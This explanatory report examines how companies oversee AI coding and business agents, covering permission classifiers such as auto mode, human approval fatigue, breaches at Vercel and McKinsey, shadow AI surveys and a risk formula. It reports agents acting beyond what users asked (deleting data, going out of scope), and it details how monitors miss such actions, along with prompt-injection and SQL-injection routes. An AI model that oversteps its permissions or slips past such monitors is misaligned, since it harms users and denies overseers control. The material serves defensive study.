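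Marta may know that a colleague still needs one of the branches, even if that isn't recorded on the platform. A fixed rule, such as "never delete a branch on the shared server", applies the same way every time, but it also blocks the deletion she wants. A second model can compare the action with her request and allow only the deletions she asked for, but it can wrongly allow or block one.

### A model as the judge

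Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides most of Claude Code's permission requests instead of the user. Fixed rules first let through actions that Anthropic considers routine, and the classifier judges the rest in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and blocks uncertain cases, so on its own it would block 8.5% of safe actions. If it blocks an action, the classifier reasons about that action at greater length. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

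The longer reasoning also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted. The full system missed 17% of them, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because they may contain hidden instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

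OpenAI built a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. A separate agent decides whether to allow any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. According to OpenAI, sessions stop to wait for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. *Auto-review* calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the coding agent's standing limits stay the same.

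### People and the model on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an August experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the experiment was about their approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

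Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had stopped. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly better than auto mode alone.

People's rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random. If it didn't, people who click quickly may just have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue also can't fully explain people's low rate, since the early 17% was already very low.

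The testers in the study had no project of their own to lose, so people may well be more careful at work. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions. But the gap is very large. Even if people stopped three times as many such commands on their own projects, they would stop only about 41% of them.

People review commands much better when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses a browser game in which players made 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands. About a third of the commands were threats, and players caught two thirds of them. The players and commands differed from Anthropic's, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that people can recognise many dangerous commands but stop looking for them when nearly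 every request is safe. The players' vigilance also led them to block 45% of harmless requests to clear out old build files.

Developers admit to some of this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that care in one task doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who hadn't.

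### What the usage data can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because an attentive person would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were safe. OpenAI's reviewing agent approves an even higher percentage.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting an agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check at all. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, so a platform shouldn't turn them into a permanent rule.

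Among the Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes. Fewer interruptions could have helped, but auto mode was optional, and the people who chose it may already have been the heaviest users of agents. They may also have submitted smaller changes. A company could test the effect by switching auto mode on for randomly chosen teams and counting the changes that pass review.

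Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

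These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Users also choose the mode to suit the work. If they switch to manual approval for production systems, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes, manual sessions will offer more chances to do serious damage. The sample does show that manual approval failed to prevent some serious, unrequested harm in real work.

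### Why the miss rate ranges from 7% to 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In a typical request, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket, on a system that also held similar jobs the user hadn't meant. For each request, the researchers had an exact list of what the agent was allowed to change. Agents attempted 142 changes outside those lists, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%).

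| Test of auto mode | Dangerous cases | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji, Li and colleagues, April | 142 changes beyond an ambiguous request | 81% | 19.8% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions | 7% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |

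The rates differ mainly because they come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases came from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so each had looked wrong to somebody. In the stress test, the forbidden targets closely resembled the permitted ones, and the judge had to work out whether the user's words covered a particular job or file, which is a known weakness of the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

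The two tests also counted differently. The 81% includes changes that the classifier never judged, and among those it did judge, the miss rate was 70.3%. Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% and doesn't contradict it. They used simulated tasks, one agent model and the April version of auto mode. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings.

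Auto mode's miss rate therefore depends on how ambiguous the dangerous actions are. Of 20 dangerous actions, it would miss about 2 if all were as clear as those in the August study, and about 16 if all were as ambiguous as those in the stress test. Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the ambiguous cases, so nobody knows whether a person would have done better, though the owner of the jobs would at least know which ones to keep.

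Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks by outsiders, with 720 prompt injection attempts on each model. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. It gives clearer evidence for OpenAI's reviewing agent, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

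### Showing the judge what a command does

A command's text may not reveal its effect. The command `make clean` is commonly used to remove temporary files, but it runs whatever steps the project's files list under "clean". Depending on the project, those steps may delete only temporary files or may delete the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records what changes. A model acting as a judge then compares those changes with the user's request, and Caper keeps or undoes them. The researchers tested several judges on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a harmful tool.

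| Judge | Tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 71.6% |
| Mostly fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 69.6% |
| Auto mode | 62.7% |
| Caper | 7.8% |

The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's own model. When Caper's model had only the conversation and the command, it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of these tasks, compared with 1.0% when it had the observed effects.

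The same idea may help people. In the survey of 203 developers, those who inspected the exact changes to code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action without much scrutiny. But a trial run only works for effects that stay inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't work for sending an email to a customer.

### When users write the rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising an AI agent with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second saw only the 10 actions a model referred to them. A third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending,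 sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person's own rules, with "ask" as an option | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because people mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of them, so much of the benefit of detecting them was lost.

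Some of those approvals may have been sincere, since a traveller might welcome $12 travel insurance that the assistant wasn't told to buy. Yan also recruited some members of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. The results are a reason to doubt rules that have the agent ask for approval, but they aren't evidence against firm limits set by a platform's owner.

### Matching the judge to the decision

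Fixed rules suit actions that are wrong no matter what the user wanted, such as sending every customer's bank details to an outside address. Anthropic designed auto mode to never approve sending code or secrets outside the company, and administrators can add their own bans. The Prisma accident showed that such rules should check more than a command's name.

A second model is well suited to reviewing the many technical requests where an attentive expert would easily see the danger and a wrong refusal only means a retry. Auto mode's 0.4% rate of wrong blocks makes this practical, at least for work like that of Anthropic's staff. Auto mode is now the default for Claude Code's terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so a company that wants a different default has to set one.

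People should make the decisions that are hard to reverse or that depend on information the platform doesn't have. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three Anthropic customers that divide the work this way. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers ban the most dangerous commands and leave routine ones to auto mode. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, but the division makes sense.

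An agent should also refer ambiguous requests to a person, preferably with a question rather than an approval prompt. If Marta types "clean up my old branches", the agent can list six branches and ask which ones she means. She has to read the list to answer, whereas she could click "approve" without reading anything.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of single requests. A plan comes before the work begins and covers things the user cares about, such as what the agent will change and how. Developers already intervene over these things. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task and 51% because it changed more than they had asked, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

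Rejecting a plan also rules out a whole approach, while refusing one action leaves the agent free to try the same approach with a different command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between the two.

In many of the 39% of cases, users probably just wanted the work done differently and hadn't caught a danger. Anthropic's experiment hid its dangerous command in a single request, so it can't show whether people would notice one in a plan. A plan also can't cover what the agent reads later, including hidden instructions. The platform therefore has to enforce the approved plan as a limit and ask for approval again if the agent needs to go beyond it.

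Long tasks may need further checks along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for timing these checks by weighing the time each one takes against the work a user would have to redo if an early mistake went unnoticed. Of 48 people who tried it, 81% preferred it to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The study measured ordinary mistakes, not dangerous actions, but the method would suit Priya's invoices. She could approve the list of customers and the kind of reply each should get, then look through the finished batch before anything goes out.

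## Does central control reduce risk or push staff to unapproved tools?

A platform's permission checks, sandboxes and approval prompts only protect work that staff do on the platform. An employee who finds it too slow or limited can open a free chatbot in another browser tab. Tighter control could therefore make the company less safe even as it makes the platform safer. Two breaches in early 2026 show that unsupervised tools and company-run platforms can both expose a great deal of data. It is harder to establish whether strict rules drive staff to other tools.

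### The case for each side

If a connector to a file-sharing service starts leaking documents on a single platform, the security team can look up which agents use it, check the log for the files they opened, and switch the connector off for everybody. If twenty teams run their own agents, the security team first has to find all the agents and then make sense of twenty different logs. A central team also builds knowledge that most teams lack. The founder of PocketOS didn't know that his token for managing web addresses could delete a database, but somebody who reviewed tokens every week might well have known.

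Some projects also need more people than one team can supply. PYMNTS's *How to Manage Risks When Employees Use AI Secretly for Work* describes a Wolters Kluwer tool that helped banks cut loan processing from weeks to days. Van der Meulen, one of the MIT researchers whose advice the article reports, says no individual employee could have done that with a chatbot, because many people had to build the system and connect it to other systems.

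One argument for local control is that staff know things the central team doesn't. An employee handling a failed invoice knows which case notes matter, while a central reviewer sees only a request to read case notes. Approval queues are also especially damaging to experiments. If a prototype takes 15 minutes to build and will probably fail, few people will wait three weeks for permission to try it.

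Staff with deadlines may use unapproved tools rather than wait. Deel, a payroll and HR company, cites an estimate by Espinosa, whose firm works with medical-device makers, that about 60% of these manufacturers have some unauthorised AI use. He says engineers turn to it because the approved documentation platforms are too slow for their submission deadlines.

A standard set of tools can also fail people whose needs the central team overlooked. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Some worked at companies that banned AI but secretly used it because they were unwilling to give up the productivity it gave them. One described the choice as whether to "use it behind the scenes" and keep the job.

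### Vercel and the "Allow All" button

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In June 2025, Context.ai, a small company, released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents could make documents and act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. This gave Context.ai an OAuth token with broad access to the employee's Google account.

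Trend Micro, a security company, traces the attack to malware that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems, hired investigators, informed one customer and closed the product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also stolen users' tokens and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

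According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, the settings a program loads when it runs, which often include keys and passwords. The attacker could read the ones that customers hadn't marked as "sensitive". Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers, then a small number of additional accounts. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, and closed the incident on 16 October.

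Each company emphasized the other's failure. Vercel's chief executive, quoted by the news site The Stack, said the employee "got compromised via the breach" of Context.ai. Context.ai pointed out that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's settings appeared to have let the employee grant such broad access. The statements are compatible, but Context.ai's point about settings is more useful to a platform's owner. If Vercel had required an administrator to approve broad access by outside apps, the employee's click would have created an approval request instead of an access token.

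The research firm Forrester argues in *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* that the attackers exploited a "definition gap" rather than a procurement gap. A company that reviews only its contracted suppliers won't review a tool that one employee signed up for, but a list of every app connected to staff accounts would include it.

The breach is therefore a good argument for central control over connections, but a weaker one for a list of approved tools, since an approved supplier with the same permissions could have lost the same token. It also isn't evidence that strict rules push staff to unapproved tools. Neither company has said that the employee chose Context.ai because Vercel had refused or delayed something else.

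### McKinsey and the central store

The consulting firm McKinsey had a central platform, Lilli, of the kind Vercel's employee bypassed. Its staff of more than 40,000 use Lilli to chat with a model and search the firm's research. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a security start-up with one employee, directed an AI agent to look for weaknesses in Lilli.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that publicly available instructions for programmers listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where other programs send requests. Twenty-two required no login, and one of these saved users' searches to a database. It handled the text of each search safely but copied the names of the data fields directly into a database command, so an outsider could hide a command in a field name. This is SQL injection, the older attack that David C contrasted with prompt injection. The agent used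 the database's error messages to refine its attempts and began to receive live data after fifteen rounds.

CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack took two hours and $20 of AI usage. He also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for over two years.

According to CodeWall, the agent could access 46.5 million chat messages stored as plain text, 57,000 user accounts and a list of 728,000 files. It could also change the system prompts, the standing instructions that shape Lilli's answers. An attacker could have rewritten those prompts to give every consultant subtly bad advice.

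McKinsey (2026) said it fixed the flaw within hours of confirming it. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised third party had accessed client data or confidential client information. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*).

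These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A critical commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), separates what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it took away. The 46.5 million messages are what it could have reached. McKinsey's statement is about what somebody opened, and it covers client information, not every internal message. CodeWall says it read only the minimum it needed to confirm the flaws, but it published no screenshots or other proof of how much that was. The commentary still considers the flaw credible, and McKinsey's repair supports this.

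When a company keeps everything in one place, a single flaw can expose much of it. In Lilli, one badly written endpoint exposed conversations from across the firm and the instructions behind every answer. Such flaws may be common. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, security researchers who ran their own test after the Lilli reports, write that the worst vulnerabilities in company assistants often lie in the surrounding infrastructure and are unrelated to the AI.

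But with Lilli, one team closed all 22 endpoints for the whole firm the day after CodeWall's first email. If McKinsey's consultants had used personal chatbot accounts instead, their conversations would have been spread across services that McKinsey could neither inspect nor repair, so the incident doesn't show that scattered tools would be safer.

A company can also set rules centrally without storing all its chats in one place. The platform can record who used which tool and when, but keep the text of chats in separate stores for each team and delete that text early. If McKinsey's staff had sent messages at a steady rate for 30 months, deleting them after three months would have left about 4.7 million in the database instead of 46.5 million. The number would be somewhat higher if use was growing. Early deletion would also leave investigators less to read if an agent had leaked something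 six months earlier.

System prompts need different treatment because the platform can't delete them. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends access controls, version histories and integrity checks so that a company can detect and reverse unauthorised changes. CodeWall claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", but that depends on whether the company logs changes to its database.

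### How many people use unapproved tools?

Five surveys found that shadow AI is common, but their figures differ widely. Lenovo's is the lowest (HCAMag, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). BlackFog's and Ricoh's are both about half (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*; Hale, 2026, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*). Cybernews's is higher (Journal of Accountancy, *Lurking in the shadows*), and PagerDuty's is the highest (Udinmwen, 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*).

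| Sponsor | People asked | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time staff at large organisations in 12 countries | Using AI without IT oversight | Up to a third |
| BlackFog, January 2026 | 2,000 UK and US staff at companies with over 500 employees | Using AI tools the employer hadn't sanctioned | 49% |
| Ricoh, October 2026 | Workers | Using unapproved tools every month | Half |
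| Cybernews, 2025 | Over 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools the company hadn't formally approved | 59% |
| PagerDuty, June 2026 | Office workers | Secretly using banned AI tools | Two thirds |

Part of the variation comes from the wording. If a company has never approved or banned any AI tool, all its staff's AI use is "unapproved", even though nobody has broken a rule. Such companies may be common. In a July 2026 survey reported in Merge's *The 2026 state of enterprise AI governance*, 73% of employees said their company had no formal, enforced policy on AI access. Merge, BlackFog and PagerDuty all sell software to companies, and a large problem helps Merge and BlackFog in particular to sell theirs.

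In a 2025 study of 48,000 people, summarised in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. People who hide their AI use from their managers may also hide it from a survey, so the true rate could be higher.

Fortune (2025) reports an MIT study in which workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. The widely repeated 90% figure is easy to misread because it is a share of companies, not of workers.

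For a platform's owner, the most worrying survey answers are about connecting AI tools to other systems. TechIntelPro reports that 51% of respondents to BlackFog's survey had connected unapproved AI tools to other work systems without IT approval. Merge found that 62% of employees connected AI directly to their email. Pasting a paragraph into a chatbot exposes that paragraph, but a connected tool may keep its access for months after its user has forgotten about it, as the Context.ai token shows.

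Estimates of the cost are less reliable. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites IBM's 2025 data breach study, which estimated that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations where shadow AI was widespread. Those organisations may also have had weaker security in general, which would make their breaches more expensive whatever tools their staff used.

### Do bans and slow approval cause it?

In Merge's survey, 28% of employees said IT approval was so slow that they skipped asking, and 57% said they would use AI more if access came faster. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed. These answers make it plausible that slow approval or a lack of approved options pushes staff to unapproved tools. But they are employees' own accounts of why they broke or might break a rule, and slow IT is an easy thing to blame.

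Unapproved use can also lead to a ban, rather than result from one. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it discovered that employees had put source code into a public chatbot. A later survey would find both a ban and past unapproved use at the company, even though the use came first.

Other figures suggest that blocked access is only part of the explanation. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used shadow AI, though they are the people best placed to get a tool approved. In the 2025 study of 48,000 people, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. An approved tool therefore doesn't always replace the public one. The approved tool may be worse, or employees may be used to the public one.

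The interviews with blind and low-vision professionals support the claim that bans don't stop everybody. People often combine this with a separate claim, that bans *increase* risky use. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees use a public chatbot, and 30 carry on secretly after a ban. The ban has halved the number of users, but whether the company is safer depends on what the remaining 30 now do. They may take less care because nobody can advise them, or more because they fear getting caught.

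The closest thing to causal evidence comes from Italy's nationwide ChatGPT ban in 2023. The ban took effect almost overnight, so *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) could compare Italian behaviour with an estimate, based on other countries' data, of what would have happened without it. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and then fell back over the next three. The average increase over that week was 20.6 percentage points on the paper's measure of search interest.

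This is fairly strong evidence that a ban makes some people look for a way around it, but it doesn't show how many succeeded or whether they were doing company work. A follow-up paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), notes that many organisations forbid VPNs on their own devices and networks, so people probably used them mainly on private devices at home. An employer that blocks a chatbot may likewise see less traffic on company laptops and more on personal phones that it can't monitor.

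How a company writes its rules may matter as much as how strict they are. Deel cites a study of 433 office workers, who reported less intention to work around security policies when the policies were clearer and more when there were too many of them. The study measured intentions rather than actions, and a study of this kind can't easily show whether the policies or the intentions came first. But writing clear rules takes few resources, so acting on the finding would be reasonable.

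A large company could test whether slow approval causes shadow AI by giving departments faster approval in a random order, then comparing traffic from their laptops to unapproved services. An anonymous survey could cover use on phones. Until somebody does this, the evidence for the claim is mainly correlation and self-reports.

### What companies know about their own agents

The argument for central control depends on the centre having a complete inventory, a usable log and a quick way to revoke access, which many companies lack. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents.

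TechInformed, a technology news site, gives the wording behind the two best-known results: 94% of respondents were "very or somewhat confident" that their agents did not have more access than needed, and 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. The 65% consists of 29% who reported a measurable impact on the organisation and 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm. The results don't break the harm down by type or severity.

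The two figures can both be true, because the first is about permissions and the second is about behaviour. An agent with exactly the right permissions can still do something nobody intended, like the invoice agent in OpenAI's example that renewed a subscription. A company may also have tightened an agent's access after an incident. The 94% is harder to reconcile with the 33% who said new agents received only the access their task required. At least 61% of respondents must have been confident that their agents had no excess access without limiting new agents' access in this way.

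SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 47% of the companies it covers lacked an automated central inventory of all their agents: 18% had a manual inventory and 28% had only a partial view. It also reports that 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days, and only 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. These gaps show that a company can have a central policy without central control, but not that companies with good inventories had fewer incidents.

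Approved lists can also become outdated. Cequence Security's press release *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 14% of organisations let agents connect to outside tools through MCP without restriction. Of the organisations that used an approved list, only 49% had a dedicated team regularly maintaining and auditing it. The press release also says that 31% of agent pilots have been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, but this appears to misstate the result. According to TechInformed, 31% of respondents gave one of those answers when asked what had happened to most of the pilots that didn't reach production.

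Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 445 IT and security professionals, found a similar rate of problems. Claw Times reports that 53% of respondents had seen agents exceed their intended permissions and only 8% said this never happened. Zenity, which sells governance software for agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions.

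Neither survey gives the risk from a single agent. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of going out of scope in a year, a company with 100 agents has a 63% chance of at least one case. A high percentage of companies can therefore be affected even if each agent rarely goes out of scope.

Survey respondents also report less confidence when questions are more specific. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. When asked for their two main controls on AI, a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option.

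Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made an agent useful, so companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Many Claude Code users have written broad allow rules, which suggests that individuals also put off restricting their agents.

### Central limits and local choices

Many companies could keep most of the benefits of both central control and experimentation by dividing the decisions. A central team would control sign-in, logging and a few firm limits, and other teams would choose their own tools and methods within those limits.

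| | The centre decides | The team decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | How people and agents sign in, and how to revoke their access | Who on the team may use each agent |
| Tools | Which services may connect to company accounts, and which actions nobody may take | Which of the permitted tools each agent gets |
| Records | What every agent must log, and how long to keep it | Which results to check, and how often |
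| Experiments | Which data and connections an experimental environment may have | What to try there |

Researchers who study staff-chosen AI tend to recommend something similar. *Bring Your Own AI*, from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, argues that bans won't work and that leaders should set guidelines within which employees can experiment. PYMNTS reports that, in the same line of work, employees are responsible for using AI well as a personal tool, while the organisation is responsible for AI it builds into a shared system. Under that distinction, Priya would be responsible for her first prototype, and the company for the version her whole team uses every morning.

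Nandakumara divides responsibility slightly differently. The business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for the outcome, and the security chief for what the agent can access and how quickly somebody can stop it. This gives the person who benefits from broader access a reason to care about the damage it might do.

Several organisations already work roughly like this. Microsoft and Singapore's GovTech set central limits on what staff may build without review, and Cloudflare's employees choose among tools behind one gateway. Their published results are mostly about adoption. High adoption suggests the limits are tolerable, but it doesn't measure how many people also use unapproved tools or how many incidents the limits prevented.

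A central team can rarely insist on a single platform. The Cloud Security Alliance survey found that only 5% of organisations used one agent platform and 43% used four or more. The shared controls then have to be identity and logging, which can extend across several platforms, and they need to distinguish people from agents. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), commissioned by the identity company Aembit, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly do so.

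Under a mixed arrangement, teams still have to wait when they want a connection that the central team hasn't approved, and that is when they are most tempted to bypass central control. The company can make waiting easier by offering a restricted version immediately. For example, an employee who wants to try a product like AI Office Suite could start the same day with a test account and invented documents while the security team decides whether the product needs access to a real mailbox.

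## How can an organisation weigh tighter access against faster work?

A company can compare ways of granting access with one formula:

net value = value of the work done − cost of controls − (chance of a serious incident × its loss)

Every term has to cover the same period, such as a quarter. The part in brackets is the expected loss, which is the average loss over many such periods. A 1% chance of losing $5 million in a quarter therefore counts as $50,000.

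The value of the work is the easiest factor to estimate. A company can sample past projects and work out the hours saved or money earned, counting failures as zero. But the experiments a slow process prevents may be worth less than the ones that get through, because people probably give up first on the ideas they care about least.

Controls require spending on software and security staff, and employees lose time waiting. If a control prevents some work entirely, that loss already lowers the first term, so the company shouldn't count it again.

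The loss includes repairs, lost business, compensation and fines. Salim, Reid and colleagues (2013), in *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control*, show how to cap part of it. If a hospital is fined 2 units for each leaked patient record, a query that returns ten records can cost at most 20 units in fines, and one that returns a hundred can cost at most 200. Narrower access can therefore reduce the size of a loss as well as its likelihood.

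The chance of an incident is the hardest term to estimate. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, a report by researchers at IBM and the US Department of Defense, also define risk as probability times damage, and they admit that their probabilities are guesses. They argue that every access rule is already a guess about how people will behave, so an organisation may as well state that guess openly. They recommend ranking risks before putting numbers on them. Most security teams could agree that an agent reading outsiders' email is more likely to leak data than one reading internal manuals, even if nobody could give a percentage for either.

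### An invented example

Suppose each experiment is worth $2,000 and a serious incident costs $5 million. All the figures in this example are invented and cover one quarter.

| Arrangement | Experiments | Value of work | Cost of controls | Chance of incident | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central review | 60 | $120,000 | $0 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $115,000 |
| Broad production access | 100 | $200,000 | $0 | 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
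| Sandboxes | 90 | $180,000 | $30,000 | 0.2% | $10,000 | $140,000 |

In this example, the reviewers are already on the payroll, so central review adds no separate cost. Its main drawback is that 40 experiments don't happen. If the company had to pay more than $15,000 a quarter for reviewers, central review would be a worse choice than broad access.

Sandboxes are worth $25,000 more than central review after expected losses, but different inputs would change the order. Before losses, broad access is worth $60,000 more than the sandboxes' net value, so at $5 million per incident it beats sandboxes only if its chance of an incident is below 1.2%. Sandboxes are worth $30,000 more than central review before losses but add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an incident, so central review is better once an incident costs more than $30 million. A bank or hospital could plausibly face a loss that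 large.

The company's own results could easily mislead it. In a quarter without an incident, it earns $200,000 with broad access, $150,000 with sandboxes and $120,000 with central review. If the chance of an incident is 2% each quarter, the company has a 67% chance of going five years without one. A manager who looked only at past results would probably conclude that broad access was best.

### What the formula leaves out

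Nobody knows the incident rates well, and a company can't learn them quickly from its own history. To be 95% confident that the chance of an incident is below 1.2% a quarter, it would need about 250 quarters (62 years) without one. Comparing the arrangements over a range of assumed rates, to see which is best across most of the range, is more useful.

The formula also treats a 2% chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a certain bill of $100,000. That is reasonable for a large company, but a start-up with $3 million in the bank might not survive the incident. Some losses, such as a secret becoming public, are permanent for a company of any size. Parkinson and colleagues recommend banning access whose misuse nobody can undo, or requiring approval for each use.

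A company's accounts also leave out much of the harm to other people. When PocketOS lost its database, car rental firms had to deal with customers whose bookings had vanished. If an incident cost the company $5 million and its customers another $30 million, sandboxes would still be the better choice based on the company's losses alone. Counting everyone's losses would put central review slightly ahead, at $85,000 to $80,000.

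Finally, agents on a shared platform can fail together. Suppose 50 agents each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000. The expected loss is $50,000 whether they fail independently or together, but if they fail together, the company has a 1% chance of losing $5 million in one day.

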